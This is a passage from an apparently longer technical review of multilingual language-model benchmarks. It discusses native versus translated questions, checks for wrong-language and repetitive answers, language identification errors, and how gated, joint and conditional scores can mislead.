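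Word matching is more of a concern for *MultiWikiQA*, where the model being tested does get the passage. A language model wrote the questions from Wikipedia articles in each language, which is how the benchmark can cover more than 300 languages. To check quality, 156 people (about five per language) rated how fluent the questions were in 30 of the languages. That leaves around nine tenths of the languages unchecked, and the ratings cover only fluency, so a question rated as fluent could still be trivial.

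*NativQA* (2025) starts from queries by native speakers. Its dataset, MultiNativQA, has about 64,000 manually annotated question-answer pairs in seven languages. The queries cover 18 topics and come from nine regions, so at least one language appears in more than one region. Covering more than one region is useful because people who share a language often differ in culture. For example, all 102 Spanish questions in the 2024 version of CaLMQA come from one website, Todoexpertos, and are unlikely to represent both Peru and Spain.

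### Harder questions or weaker models

All of these methods produce more authentic questions than translation does, but they give up the main advantage of a parallel benchmark, which is that scores can be compared across languages. If a model scores 40% in one language and 25% in another, it may be worse at the second language, or the questions in that language may be harder. We can't tell which from the scores alone, even if we add more questions of the same kind.

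In MultiLoKo, Tagalog, a language of the Philippines, had the second-highest average score of the 31 languages across 11 models, ahead of nearly all the European ones. Hupkes and Bogoychev suspect that the Tagalog writers asked simpler questions, although all the writers had the same instructions, so they don't conclude that models are exceptionally good at Tagalog.

They tried to separate the two explanations by asking the local questions in English translation. If a set of questions is intrinsically hard, it should stay hard in English. The ranking of languages from easiest to hardest stayed fairly similar, with a correlation of 0.79, but a few languages moved many places. Bengali rose from 26th to 4th and Hindi from 14th to 5th, so the models apparently knew many of the answers but had trouble with the languages. Russian fell from 7th to 21st.

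In most languages, models scored higher on the local questions in the original language than in English translation, with an average difference of 6 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 3 points for GPT-4o. Even the best models gave correct answers in both languages to fewer than half of the questions they answered correctly in at least one. So a low English score doesn't prove that the questions are difficult, because the model may know some of the answers only in the original language.

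MultiLoKo is also useful for measuring how much the choice between local and translated questions matters. Hupkes and Bogoychev compared each model's score on the local questions in a language with its score on English questions that people had translated into that language:

| Model | Average score on local questions | Local score minus translated score, by language |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 34.4% | −21 to +15 points |
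| Llama 3.1 405B | 34.3% | −13 to +17 points |
| GPT-4o | 34.0% | −22 to +14 points |

GPT-4o scored 22 points higher on the translated questions than on the local ones in one language, and 14 points lower in another. (The paper defines the sign of this difference in two opposite ways, and only the definition in the table is consistent with the other results.) The positive and negative differences almost cancel out, so the average over all languages changes by less than a point for these three models.

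Some of the range is noise. With 250 questions per language in each condition, the difference between two scores near 34% has a standard error of about 4 points. Among 30 languages, chance alone would produce a largest difference of roughly 9 points. Differences of 20 points are well beyond that, but a 5-point gap in a single language could easily be due to chance.

The 11 models ranked in the same order on local and translated questions. Hupkes and Bogoychev conclude that translated tests may be adequate for comparing models on average, but not for deciding which languages need work. The first claim is less well supported than the second. The models' averages ranged from 2.5% to 34.4%, and almost any reasonable test would rank models that far apart in the same order. The top three were within half a point of each other, too close for their order to mean anything on either set of questions.

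A native benchmark also supports comparisons between models within a language, because every model gets the same questions. If one model answers 30 of CaLMQA's 53 Kirundi questions well and another answers 12, the comparison holds whether or not the Kirundi questions are harder than the Spanish ones. Comparing scores between languages is a problem, because the difference may come from the difficulty of the questions.

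### Questions whose answer depends on the place

Roh, Ju and Lee (2025), in *XLQA*, tried to keep the questions parallel while letting the answers vary. They argue that independently written sets such as CaLMQA and NativQA make it hard to compare languages systematically, whereas translated sets rest on the false assumption that a question has the same answer everywhere. Their example is a question about how long the Twin Towers took to build. The answer is 11 years for the World Trade Center in New York, but a Korean speaker may well mean the LG Twin Towers in Seoul, which took four years, and a Chinese speaker may mean a building in Tianjin that took six. An ordinary translated benchmark would mark "four years" wrong in Korean.

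The researchers started from 3,000 English questions in existing benchmarks, including MKQA. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 translated them into seven languages and back. They dropped any question whose meaning had changed in any language. GPT-4.1 then searched the web and answered each question for the place associated with each language. Where an answer conflicted with the English one, three people examined it and its supporting evidence, and the researchers kept the item only if at least two agreed.

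By this method, the answer depends on the place for 2,356 of the 3,000 questions (78.5%, although the paper prints 73.9%). That is surprisingly high, given that the original benchmarks assumed a single answer. A question is counted if the answer in any one language conflicts, so any GPT-4.1 errors that the human checkers missed would inflate the share.

Roh and colleagues reported separate results for three fairly small open-weight models. The scores below are the percentage of answers that exactly matched a reference answer. The last two columns give the models' mean scores in the seven languages other than English.

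| Model | English, same answer everywhere | English, answer varies | Other languages, same answer everywhere | Other languages, answer varies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 59.1 | 37.7 | 40.4 | 17.6 |
| Qwen3 14B | 64.0 | 32.5 | 35.2 | 12.5 |
| EXAONE 7.8B | 53.7 | 23.6 | 15.6 | 5.9 |

Scores are much lower on the questions whose answer varies, even in English, where the model needs to know nothing about Korea or China. The drop in English is 21 to 32 percentage points, so these questions must be harder or more ambiguous for reasons besides local knowledge. The drop in the other languages is 10 to 23 points, which is no larger on the whole, but it is larger as a share of the score. Gemma loses 36% of its score in English and 56% in the other languages, and the other two models show the same pattern less strongly. Missing local knowledge therefore probably explains some of the loss,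 but less than the raw drop suggests.

Questions with a fixed answer are more useful for comparing languages because both they and their answers are the same in every language, which leaves translation quality as the main complication. Gemma's scores of 59.1% in English and 40.4% in other languages measure its language gap better than any comparison between two natively written sets, but they don't measure how well Gemma knows Korea.

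### Do native tests agree better with human judgement?

Wu and colleagues compared native and translated tests by checking which ones agree with people's preferences. They ranked 30 models on several benchmarks and compared each ranking with the one from Chatbot Arena, a website where users see replies from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. They used the Arena ranking from 30 December 2024 and measured agreement with Spearman's correlation.

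| Test | Origin | Chinese | French, German, Spanish and Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMMLU (exam questions) | Written in Chinese | 0.68 | – |
| MMLU (exam questions) | Google Translate | 0.47 | 0.30 to 0.40 |
| Global-MMLU (exam questions) | Translation, partly by people | 0.49 | 0.33 to 0.42 |
| XQuAD (reading) | Translation | 0.11 | 0.15 to 0.30 (no French) |
| ARC (science questions) | Google Translate | 0.82 | 0.74 to 0.80 |
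| MGSM (mathematics problems) | Translation | 0.86 | 0.71 to 0.85 |

From the first three rows, Wu and colleagues conclude that localised benchmarks are crucial and that translation is not enough. One native test in one language is weak evidence for this. CMMLU also has different questions from MMLU, taken from different exams. And the highest correlations in the table belong to two translated tests, one of which is plain Google Translate output. The subject of a test matters at least as much as whether it was translated.

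The correlations are also imprecise. With 30 models, a correlation of 0.68 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.42 to 0.84, and one of 0.49 has an interval of roughly 0.15 to 0.72. These intervals overlap, but the difference could still be real, because both correlations come from the same 30 models and may share much of their error. A proper test would need to account for how similarly CMMLU and MMLU rank the models.

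A test can correlate weakly with Arena votes and still measure what it is supposed to measure. Writing tasks made up 30 to 45% of the user requests that Wu and colleagues sampled from the Arena and a similar collection. A model could be excellent at finding facts in a passage, which is what XQuAD tests, and still write letters that users dislike. XQuAD may also be too easy for recent models, in which case small differences in how they format a short answer would determine much of the ranking.

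The correlations are some reason to prefer CMMLU to a translated MMLU for predicting which models users will like in Chinese. But all five languages in the comparison are in the two highest of Joshi and colleagues' resource classes, so the correlations don't show which kind of test to prefer for low-resource languages such as Kirundi or Fijian.

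## How is the surface quality of an answer checked?

A model asked about King Ntare of Burundi in a language other than English may answer in English, or repeat one phrase until it reaches its length limit. Software can detect both failures without checking the facts in the answer. Arora and colleagues built such a check for the 2024 version of CaLMQA, and they consider passing it necessary for an answer to be correct.

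They sent each model only the question, with no instruction about which language to use, because people usually ask for information that way. An answer could run to 2,048 tokens, and the model always took the most probable next token. The check then works like this:

1. If the model's API (the interface through which other software sends it questions) returned an error message, the answer fails.
2. One of two free language identification programs, polyglot or langid, guesses the language of the answer. If the guess differs from the language of the question, the answer fails.
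3. A tokenizer from OpenAI splits the answer into tokens. If a stretch of at least 20 consecutive tokens occurs at least four times, the answer fails.
4. Any remaining answer passes.

The third step checks for degenerate repetition. Once a phrase has occurred a few times, the model tends to assign a higher probability to it occurring again, and a model that always takes the most probable token may repeat it indefinitely. When asked in Tswana about the science of sleep paralysis, Aya-13B (called AYA-101 in Rajaee and colleagues' translation experiments) repeated "Go a kgonega gore" (roughly "it is possible that") over and over.

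### Seven models in 2024

The preprint reports these macro-averages:

| Model | Repetition | Wrong language | No surface issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.26% | 4.56% | 95.23% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 1.47% | 5.50% | 93.06% |
| GPT-4o | 2.80% | 4.65% | 92.28% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.05% | 0.81% | 57.83% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 12.74% | 32.62% | 57.83% |
| Aya-13B | 52.34% | 21.61% | 37.76% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.60% | 78.61% | 20.83% |

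These models are all obsolete, so the table is mainly useful for showing how the check works. Llama 3 70B rarely repeated itself, probably because it wrote nearly everything in English or Spanish. Mixtral often produced an apology instead of an answer. Words such as "sorry" or "understand" appeared in 31% of its answers in the low-resource languages and in none of its answers in the high-resource languages.

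Gemini 1.5 Pro had the lowest rates of wrong-language and repetitive answers, yet it failed the check more than 40% of the time. For many low-resource languages, its API returned an error message instead of an answer. An error counts as neither wrong language nor repetition, so it affects only the last column. A system could therefore score very well in the first two columns by returning errors for every language it handles poorly.

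The preprint gives 57.83% for both Gemini and Mixtral in the last column. Both values are plausible, so the match could be a coincidence, though it looks like a copying mistake. The column covers 19 languages, since the identification programs could not handle the other four. If Gemini had answered perfectly in the eleven high- and mid-resource languages and returned errors in the other eight, it would have scored 11/19, or 57.9%. Mixtral's pass rate should be between about 55%, if no answer had both problems, and 67%, if every repetitive answer was also in the wrong language. The other columns give only this range for Mixtral, so they can't rule out a mistake in its figure.

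Afar was the hardest language. Most models answered in Afar only 24 to 32% of the time. Aya-13B reached 36%, but many of its answers were repetitive. These percentages are imprecise because Afar has only 25 culturally specific questions, so 24 to 32% is six to eight answers. Even so, a 70% failure rate in one language lowers an average over 19 languages by almost 4 points. If Claude 3 Opus was in the 24 to 32% range, Afar accounts for most of its surface errors.

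Aya-13B's results also show that short answers can pass these checks. Its answers averaged 867 tokens, but those that were in the right language and free of repetition had a median length of 34 tokens, about one or two sentences. CaLMQA's questions are supposed to need answers of at least three or four sentences.

In the larger version of July 2025, Arora and colleagues still found that even the best models they tested made "critical surface-level errors" in many languages, especially the low-resource ones.

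### Switching language partway through

CaLMQA's check assigns a single language to the whole answer, so a Korean answer with one English sentence in the middle would normally pass. *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (Marchisio, Ko and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Language Confusion Benchmark to detect smaller switches as well. Its prompts, about 7,100 in total, cover 15 languages, none of them low-resource by CaLMQA's rule. In 2,600 of them, the user writes in the language they expect back. The other 4,500 are in English and request an answer in another language, for example with "Reply in Turkish".

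The researchers distinguish three sizes of error, with examples from real models:

- **Full response:** Llama 3 70B answered a Japanese request for a text about rowing with an article in English.
- **Line:** Mixtral 8x7B started a passage in Chinese about the uses of oil and finished it in German.
- **Word:** Command R, a model from Cohere, put the English word "would" into a Korean sentence.

Software finds the first two kinds by splitting the answer at line breaks and running fastText, another language identification program, on each line of more than four words. Identification programs don't work on single words, so the researchers use cruder rules for the third kind. In Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Japanese, Korean and Russian answers, the software looks for English dictionary words, skipping capitalised ones because these are often names. In answers in Latin-alphabet languages, it only looks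 for characters from other scripts, so it would catch a Chinese character in a German answer but not an English word.

The benchmark has two main scores:

line-level pass rate = answers with no wrong line / all answers

word-level pass rate = answers with no wrong line or word / answers with no wrong line

Suppose a model is asked for 100 answers in Arabic. Twenty contain at least one English line, and eight of the other 80 contain a stray English word. The line-level pass rate is 80%. The word-level pass rate counts only the 80 answers without an English line, so it is 72/80, or 90%. This second rate can be misleading by itself. A model that gives 99 answers in English and one in Arabic can have a word-level pass rate of 100%, because only the Arabic answer counts.

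Marchisio and colleagues therefore also report the harmonic mean of the two scores, which is low if either score is low. In the Arabic example, the harmonic mean is 84.7%. The share of answers without errors is the product of the two scores, which is lower, at 72%.

The table below shows some of the line-level pass rates. The last column covers only the long, complicated English prompts that the researchers collected themselves.

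| Model | Same language as prompt | Other language requested | Other language, complex prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 46.0% | 30.3% | 16.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 99.0% | 81.4% | 67.7% |
| Mistral Large | 69.9% | 58.2% | 50.5% |
| GPT-4o | 98.9% | 92.4% | 82.1% |
| Command R+ (August 2024) | 99.3% | 95.4% | 89.6% |

(The researchers work at Cohere, which makes Command R+.)

Llama's pass rate rose from 46% to 99% in a single update. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (2025) found the same pattern in the 8B versions, where Llama 3 often switched to English and Llama 3.1 hardly ever did. This failure seems to depend more on how a company trains a model to follow instructions than on whether the model can write the language. Llama 3 70B's pass rate on six languages, including Arabic and Korean, fell from 94.7% before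 that training to 12.1% after it. Poor results in Afar probably have a different cause, since there is so little Afar text to learn from.

The pass rate is also strict, because one wrong line fails the whole answer. When English prompts requested Turkish, 55% of Llama 3 70B's lines were in Turkish, but only 17% of its answers were entirely in Turkish. Longer answers also have more chances to fail. If each line independently had a 1% chance of being in the wrong language, 95% of five-line answers would pass but only 74% of thirty-line answers.

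The benchmark limits this effect by stopping each answer at 100 tokens, although some models fit more text into 100 tokens than others, and a model that stops early has an advantage. Because of the limit, the benchmark can't detect a switch later in a long answer. It also doesn't test for repetition.

The results also depend on temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of tokens is. At temperature 0, where the model always takes the most probable token, Command R had a word-level pass rate of 97.2% on prompts in the same language as the expected answer. At temperature 1 the rate was 86.5% overall and only 74.5% in Japanese. Arora and colleagues used temperature 0 for CaLMQA, as their published code shows. This probably makes stray foreign words rarer and loops more common than in normal use.

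### Later tests and the models of 2025

Leading models already had pass rates close to 100% in 2024 on prompts in the expected language, so later studies have tried harder conditions or finer measures. *When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (2026) ran the Language Confusion Benchmark with four worked examples in the prompt and varied their language. Evaluators often use examples to show a model what they want, but examples can cause the error that the benchmark measures. In the 2024 experiments, adding one example in a different language reduced Command R's pass rate from 98.6% to 68.3% on prompts in the expected language.

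Other studies replace the pass-or-fail rule. *Large Language Models are Easily Confused* (2024) proposes a measure based on entropy, a standard measure of how widely something is spread over several possibilities. *Language-Aware Token Boosting* (2026), a study of summaries, reports the average share of wrong-language tokens and lines in each answer, so a summary with one wrong-language line out of ten counts as 10% wrong at the line level. This is fairer to long answers, but the average makes the problem look minor even though a user who can't read that line may miss something important.

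*Language Confusion Gate* (2025) has results for more recent commercial models. It uses a test based on FLORES, a collection of sentences for testing translation, and counts the answers that contain Latin letters or Chinese or Japanese characters where they don't belong. *Language Confusion Gate* (2025) reports these rates:

| Model | Stray Chinese or Japanese characters | Stray Latin letters |
|---|---|---|
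| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.00% | 0.35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.04% | 0.50% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 0.57% | 0.67% |
| DeepSeek-v3.1 | 0.67% | 1.06% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.27% | 5.07% |

Errors this rare are hard to measure with a small test. If a model makes an error in one answer out of 200, there is a 61% chance that 100 answers will contain none. With only 53 answers, the number of Kirundi questions in CaLMQA, the chance rises to 77%.

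Rates like these may also not hold for low-resource languages. Ten of CaLMQA's twelve low-resource languages use the Latin alphabet, including Afar, Kirundi and Wolof. A test that checks only the script cannot tell Wolof from English, so it would miss the most likely error, which is an answer in English.

### When the identification program is wrong

A program such as langid compares the short sequences of letters in a text with those typical of each language on its list, and returns the best match. It cannot return a language that is not on the list. It also needs enough text to find distinctive sequences, and languages that share most of their sequences are hard to tell apart.

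Arora and colleagues tested polyglot and langid on CaLMQA's own questions, whose language they knew. The programs identified every question correctly in 14 of the 23 languages. The other nine were less reliable:

| Language | Questions identified correctly |
|---|---|
| Fijian | 98.67% |
| Russian | 97.33% |
| Tswana | 96.92% |
| Samoan | 92.00% |
| Wolof | 90.00% |
| Kirundi | 35.85% |
| Balochi, Hiligaynon, Papiamento | 0% |

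A score of 0% suggests that the language wasn't on either program's list. The programs often mislabelled Kirundi as Kinyarwanda, the closely related language of Rwanda, and labelled only 19 of the 53 questions correctly. The researchers dropped these four languages from the language check and from the overall pass rate.

To avoid failing answers written in Kirundi, an evaluator could accept either the Kirundi or the Kinyarwanda label, but then a model that answered in Kinyarwanda would also pass. Newer language identification programs cover many more languages. GlotLID, released in 2023, covers more than 1,600. This should help with languages that older programs lack, such as Hiligaynon, although a longer list also includes more closely related languages that the program could confuse.

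Closely related languages may also affect scores on the Language Confusion Benchmark. Eight of the models tested had an average pass rate above 98% on prompts in the expected language, and all eight scored lowest in Indonesian, at 92 to 97%. Indonesian and Malay are so similar that fastText may have labelled good Indonesian as Malay. The paper does not test this explanation, and the models could really be worse at Indonesian, but it would be odd for all eight to be better at Hindi and Korean.

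The effect on a score is easy to calculate. If a share *p* of a model's answers is in the right language, the program recognises a share *s* of those, and it wrongly accepts a share *f* of the others, then the measured share is

*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*).

With the Wolof figure of *s* = 0.9 and no false acceptances, a model that always answered in Wolof would score 90%. For answers, *s* is probably higher, since answers are longer than questions and these programs do better on longer texts. But the test on questions measures only *s*, not how often the programs would accept a wrong answer, such as a jumble of Afar and related languages, as Afar. If that rate, *f*, is well above zero, even the 24 to 32% for Afar is too high.

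Short answers are hard for any language identification program to classify. If a model answers the question about Ntare's name with "Ntare", the text could be in almost any language. Partly for this reason, Marchisio and colleagues removed prompts that call for a single word, a list, computer code or a choice between options. Their results therefore cannot be extended to short-answer tests such as MKQA.

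Text in an unusual script is also difficult to check. Many Hindi speakers type Hindi in Latin letters, and a check based on Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, would count all of it as the wrong language. Whether such an answer should fail depends on what the user typed and can read, so an evaluator needs to decide this before running the software.

People often mix languages on purpose, so mixed text in an answer is not always a mistake. A Japanese speaker, for example, may well write "AI" in Latin letters. *TLPO* (2026), a study of a training method to reduce language confusion, reports results for Chinese, Arabic, Korean and Japanese under two rules: one counts any English as an error, and the other treats English as neutral. The first rule penalises ordinary borrowed terms, while the second, taken literally, would not penalise an answer written entirely in English,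 which was Llama 3's usual failure.

When a prompt mixes languages, it can be unclear which language the answer should be in. Oh, Yoo and Oh, in *Evaluating LLMs' Language Confusion in Code-switching Context*, tested leading models on prompts that combine English and Korean, including some with the instruction in one language and the material in the other. The models often failed to answer in the expected language. These failures are less clear-cut than an English answer to a question in Kirundi, because a bilingual user might be happy with either language.

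### Twenty tokens are not always the same number of words

The repetition test has a bias of its own. It uses the same threshold of 20 tokens in every language, although tokenizers split words more finely in some languages than in others. If a language averages *r* tokens per word, 20 tokens cover 20/*r* words. The values of *r* below are illustrations, not measurements of particular languages:

| Tokens per word | Words in 20 tokens | Words in 2,048 tokens |
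|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 15 | 1,575 |
| 3 | 7 | 683 |
| 5 | 4 | 410 |

Suppose an answer describes four wedding customs and introduces each with the same eight words. At 1.3 tokens per word, the repeated phrase is about 10 tokens long and the answer passes. At 3 tokens per word, the phrase is 24 tokens and the answer fails. The test is therefore stricter in languages whose words are split into more tokens, where it can penalise a harmless list.

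An answer that repeats the same four words up to the limit of 2,048 tokens fails in any language, so this bias is unlikely to explain much of Aya-13B's 52%. It could matter more for the overall repetition rates of GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, which were only 1.47% and 2.80%. Their repetitions were most common in Afar and Wolof, where the tokenizer probably splits words finely. The models may have repeated themselves more in those languages, but some of the flagged answers could be false alarms.

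Counting words instead would not work everywhere, because Chinese and Japanese don't put spaces between words. Adjusting the threshold for each language using CaLMQA's 51 translated control questions might work better. If the questions take twice as many tokens in Wolof as in English, the threshold in Wolof could be 40 tokens instead of 20. Comparisons between models in the same language don't need this correction, because the check uses the same tokenizer for every model's answers.

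## Why should an answer pass the surface check before its correctness counts?

In the 2024 preprint, Arora and colleagues call high scores on the surface check "a pre-requisite for correctly addressing the questions". They don't argue for this at length, but the preprint contains two reasons for it, one about users and one about measurement.

The practical claim is that an answer that fails the check is useless to the person who asked. Someone who reads only Tswana learns nothing from an English explanation of a Tswana custom, however accurate it is. Arora and colleagues make this point about Gemini 1.5 Pro's error messages, which left speakers of some languages with nothing they could use. Qi, Fernández and Bisazza (2025), in *On the Consistency of Multilingual Context Utilization in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, likewise expect most users to find wrong-language answers useless, but they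 assume this rather than show it.

One argument for checking the surface first is that a correctness score means little for text that the scoring method was not made for. Arora and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody had developed correctness metrics for multilingual text and that the English ones might not transfer. A program that compares answers with a Tswana reference cannot sensibly score an answer in English, and an empty answer gives any method little to score.

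The measurement claim is a good reason to exclude empty answers and gibberish, but the case for excluding a fluent English answer rests on the practical claim. Passing the check shows that an answer is in Tswana, but it does not provide a metric that works in Tswana. English answers are often the easiest to grade. For the July 2025 version, Arora and colleagues measured factuality and relevance using translated answers. An evaluator who translates everything into English before scoring can grade an English answer as it is.

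Even the practical claim doesn't hold for every answer that fails the check. An answer might give the right reason for King Ntare's name in its first sentence and then repeat a phrase until it reaches the token limit. It would fail the check, but a Kirundi speaker could still learn the reason from it.

### Ungated, joint and conditional scores

Suppose that a model gives *N* answers in one language. For answer *i*, let *s* be 1 if it passes the surface check and 0 if it fails, and let *c* be 1 if it is correct, in whatever language, and 0 otherwise. Then:

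- pass rate: *P* = Σ*sᵢ* / *N*
- ungated score: *U* = Σ*cᵢ* / *N*
- joint score: *J* = Σ*sᵢcᵢ* / *N*
- conditional score: *C* = Σ*sᵢcᵢ* / Σ*sᵢ* = *J* / *P*

The ungated score counts every correct answer, whether or not it passes the surface check. The joint score counts only correct answers that pass, so it cannot be higher than the ungated score. The conditional score is the share of passing answers that are correct.

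Here is an example with two languages and 100 questions in each:

| | Pass rate | Conditional score | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language A | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| Language B | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| Macro-average | 60% | 70% | 50% |

The macro-averaged joint score is 50% because the 80 failed answers in language B count as zeros. The conditional score excludes those answers, so its average is 70%. Users care about the joint score because they don't know in advance whether an answer will be usable.

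Within each language, the joint score is the pass rate times the conditional score. This does not hold for the averages: 60% times 70% is 42%, but the average joint score is 50%. The 8-point difference is the covariance between pass rate and conditional score, which is positive because the model is more accurate in the language where it passes more often. If the conditional scores were swapped, with 50% in language A and 90% in language B, the joint scores would be 50% and 18%, with an average of 34%. The average pass rate and average conditional score would still be 60% and 70%, so a reader can't work out the average joint score from those two averages alone.

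The ungated score depends on how many of the 80 language B answers that failed the surface check are correct, which the example does not specify. The ungated average is 50% if all of them are wrong and 90% if all of them are right but in English.

### How the conditional score can mislead

The 20 passing answers in language B are not a random sample. The model may write in that language only when the subject is familiar, so these may be the answers to the easier questions.

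Suppose the developer releases an update that answers all 100 questions in language B and gets 40 right. Usable, correct answers have risen from 10 to 40, but the conditional score has fallen from 50% to 40%. A developer could also raise the conditional score by having the model return an error whenever a question looks hard. If no answer passes, the conditional score is zero divided by zero, and an evaluator who drops that language from the average rewards complete failure.

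*Learn Globally, Speak Locally* (2025) gives a real example, although it doesn't calculate the conditional score. The researchers trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, on 1,000 mathematics problems with worked solutions. One copy was trained on the problems in English and another on machine translations into ten languages. They tested the models on MGSM, the set of translated mathematics problems, and checked whether each worked solution was in the language of the question. The last column below is the joint score divided by the share of solutions in the right language.

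| Model | Solution in right language | Joint score | Conditional score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra training | 99.0% | 58.1% | 58.7% |
| Trained on English problems | 31.0% | 21.9% | 70.6% |
| Trained on translated problems | 99.7% | 45.0% | 45.1% |

The model trained on English problems has the best conditional score and the worst joint score. The averages don't show why its conditional score is so high. It may have become better at mathematics, since its score on English problems rose from 81.2% to 87.2%, or the 31% of solutions still in the right language may come mostly from easier problems or from languages it handles well.

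(The practical claim is also weaker for mathematics, because a Telugu speaker can read the final number even if the working is in English. *Learn Globally, Speak Locally* argues instead that users need to be able to check the working.)

The conditional score does have the advantage of being less affected by the language identification program's mistakes. If the program recognised only 36% of Kirundi answers, the same share as for CaLMQA's Kirundi questions, a model that always wrote in Kirundi and was right half the time would have a joint score of about 18%. Its conditional score would still be about 50% if the program recognised correct and wrong answers at the same rate.

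### Right answers in the wrong language, and the reverse

Requiring an answer to be in the right language before counting it as correct would hardly change a model's score if its wrong-language answers were nearly always incorrect anyway. Holtermann, Röttger and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Elementary Multilingual Capabilities of Large Language Models with MULTIQ*, measured both language and correctness on 27,400 prompts in 137 languages. They took 200 easy English questions, such as "How many feet does a chicken have?", and translated them with Google Translate. GlotLID identified the language of each answer. GPT-4 judged whether the answer was correct for the English version of the question, ignoring the language of the answer.

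The paper doesn't give a joint score, but multiplying the share of answers in the right language by the accuracy of those answers gives an estimate. This works here because both figures pool all the languages. "Passing" means only that the answer is in the right language, as there was no test for repetition.

| Model | Right language | Ungated score | Conditional score | Joint score (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
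| Mixtral 8x7B | 60.6% | 33.8% | 35.0% | 21.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 21.4% | 29.1% | 61.4% | 13.1% |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 50.4% | 16.6% | 21.5% | 10.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | 15.4% | 17.1% | 10.7% |

Llama 2 70B is far ahead on the conditional score but well behind Mixtral on the joint score, because more than half of its correct answers were in the wrong language. Mistral, by contrast, was the most likely to reply in the language of the question, but Holtermann and colleagues found that it often just repeated the question.

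(GPT-4 also missed some correct answers. Compared with human labels on a sample, it recognised 87% of Mistral's correct answers but only 61% of Qwen's. All the accuracy figures are therefore probably too low, and Qwen may be further ahead of Mistral than the table suggests.)

Holtermann and colleagues suggest that answering in the language of the question may make models more accurate, because five of their six models (all except Mixtral) were more accurate when they replied in that language (the conditional score) than when they replied in English. But the two sets of replies come from different mixtures of question languages. Llama 2 70B probably replied in the user's language mainly when it handled that language well, and in English when it could barely process the question. In its 50 best languages, its accuracy was 61.2% counting replies in any language, almost the same as its conditional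 score of 61.4%. To show that the reply language itself matters, one would have to ask the same questions in the same language and compare replies in that language with replies in English.

Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt and colleagues (2026), in *LinguaMap*, treat the two kinds of failure as separate problems. They call a correct answer in the wrong language a "language consistency bottleneck". A wrong answer in the right language, on a task that the model can do in English, is a "multilingual transfer bottleneck". Their two models, Qwen-3-32B and the older BLOOM-7.1B, are good examples of each. The prompts behind these figures were entirely in the target language:

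| Test | Qwen, right language | Qwen, task score | BLOOM, right language | BLOOM, task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 45.2% | 51.8% | 68.0% | 15.8% |
| MGSM (mathematics) | 65.6% | 66.6% | 34.0% | 0.7% |
| XQuAD (reading) | 81.1% | 55.5% | 98.3% | 4.2% |

BLOOM's answers on XQuAD were almost always in the right language but almost never correct. Qwen was far more accurate but used the wrong language for more than half of the exam questions. When the instructions were in English and only the question was in the target language, Qwen's share of exam answers in the right language fell to 8.4%, while its accuracy rose to 60.5%. English is a reasonable reply to English instructions, which partly excuses the fall, but the result shows that the two measures can move in opposite directions.

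Tamo and colleagues then tried to make the models answer in the right language. A model processes text in a series of steps called layers, and they retrained only the last two layers of Qwen and the last one of BLOOM. On MGSM, Qwen's share of answers in the right language rose from 65.6% to 99.2%, and its accuracy rose from 66.6% to 86.8%. BLOOM's share rose from 34% to 100%, but its accuracy rose only from 0.7% to 3.6%. So Qwen could evidently solve the problems and write in the right language, whereas BLOOM still could not do the mathematics. The training examples included worked reasoning, which may account for some of Qwen's gain in accuracy. All the languages were high-resource, and there is no reason to expect that retraining two layers would teach a model a low-resource language such as Afar.

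Qi and colleagues found a similar split when they gave four small models a passage containing the answer to a question. On multiple-choice questions, scores differed by at most 1.4 percentage points depending on whether the passage was in the language of the question, and by 0.3 points or less for three of the models. So the models could use information in another language. When they had to write the answer themselves, a notable share of their answers were correct but in the wrong language, even though the prompt specified the language.

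Qi and colleagues' scoring of written answers also shows that an accuracy score can include an unlabelled language check. Their main measure counts an answer as correct only if it contains the reference answer in the language of the question. A correct answer in another language therefore usually gets zero, unless it is a number or a name spelled the same way in both languages. They separately count answers that match a reference in another language. Without that second count, the models would have looked much worse at understanding the passages.

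This evidence supports the practical claim, because a model can know the answer and still give the user something they can't read.

### When the wrong language is readable

A bilingual person may be happy with an answer in their other language. The people who wrote CaLMQA's questions in low-resource languages also translated them into English, so they could all have read an English answer. They are probably not typical speakers of those languages, but they aren't unusual among chatbot users.

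A pass-or-fail check gives the same result for any answer in the wrong language, even if that language is a close relative or one that most speakers of the question's language learn at school. Holtermann and colleagues found that Mixtral, Mistral and Qwen answered Luxembourgish questions mostly in German, Galician questions mostly in Portuguese and Croatian questions mostly in Italian. Most Luxembourgers read German well, but an answer in Italian is much less likely to help a Croatian speaker.

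The joint score can also encourage developers to make a model less useful. Suppose a model gets 60% of Kirundi questions right when it answers in English and 10% when it answers in Kirundi. Answering in Kirundi instead of English would raise its joint score from zero to 10%, but bilingual users would get far fewer correct answers, and users who read only Kirundi would get nine wrong answers for every right one.

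The language of a reply can also reflect a model's policy rather than its ability. In *Query-Following vs Context-Anchoring*, Kim, Li Chen and Sotnikova (2026) tested what models do when a user changes language partway through a conversation. They translated 182 English conversations into German, Chinese, Spanish and Arabic, with only the user's last message in English. To answer well, the model had to remember earlier information or keep following an earlier instruction.

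| Model | Replied in English | Task accuracy without a switch | Task accuracy after the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.1% | 58.7% | 52.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 73.8% | 70.1% | 70.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 51.9% | 40.3% | 37.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7.7% | 48.5% | 49.9% |
| Command R+ | 0.8% | 11.3% | 11.4% |

(In the conversations without a switch, every message was in the other language.)

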